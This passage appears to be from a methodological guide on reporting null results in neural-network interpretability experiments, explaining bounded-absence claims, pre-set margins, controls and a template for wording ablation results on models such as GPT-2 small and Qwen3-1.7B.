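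*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* is less strict and allows a null result to support a "bounded absence", meaning that any effect on this measurement is smaller than a stated size.

Eftekharizadeh's own results show why a bound is useful. One intervention in Qwen3-1.7B deleted the direction from which the hint was easiest to recover. On a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the hint, the deletion had an effect of 0.0000, with a 95% interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030. This interval excludes any average effect larger than about 0.3% of the hint's full effect. A conclusion of "not established" omits that bound, and would fit an interval from −0.5 to 0.5 equally well.

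The paper also relies on bounded absence for its controls. Before opening the test data, Eftekharizadeh decided to count a control direction as practically inert if its 95% interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10 on the same scale. This judgement requires that a null result can sometimes support more than "not established".

However, the bound applies only to deleting one direction, and Jiang's experiments showed that copies of the same information can remain elsewhere in the model after such a deletion. A narrower interval would give a more precise estimate of the deletion's effect, but it wouldn't show that the explanation doesn't depend on the hint, so the right conclusion for that broader claim is "not established".

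A null result that bounds the effect size therefore supports only the claim that the intervention's effect was within that bound. Extending the claim to the component requires evidence that the intervention removed the information the component carries and that the readout would have detected the loss. Replacing a head's entire output with its outputs on many unrelated prompts comes much closer to removing that information than deleting one direction does. Even then, the result supports only the claim that the dependence is weak on average.

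### Wording a null result

A report of a null result should let readers see which claim the experiment tested. One suitable form is:

*Replacing (component) with (replacement value) on (inputs), while the rest of the network (responded freely or stayed fixed), changed (readout) by (estimate and 90% interval). The data exclude average effects of (bound) or more.*

For an invented head with the figures from the template example, this becomes: "We replaced the output of head 4 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small with its output on random three-name sentences and let the rest of the network respond freely. On 100 indirect object prompts from ten templates, this changed the logit difference by an average of 0.02 (90% interval −0.33 to 0.37, allowing for shared templates). The data exclude average effects of about 0.37 or more in either direction."

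The conclusion that follows depends on the margin and the controls:

| Result | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| The interval lies inside a margin fixed beforehand | "The average effect of this ablation is smaller than the margin of 0.2." |
| The researcher fixed no margin | "The data exclude average effects of 0.37 or more." |
| The interval extends beyond the margin | "The experiment did not establish whether the effect is negligible." |
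| The readout failed its positive control | "The experiment was uninformative about this component." |

None of these results supports the claim that head 4 in layer 6 is not involved in the task. Researchers should also report how often the experiment detected a known effect about as large as the bound. Publishing the effect for each prompt, with its template, would let others recalculate the interval, try a stricter margin or combine the estimate with their own.
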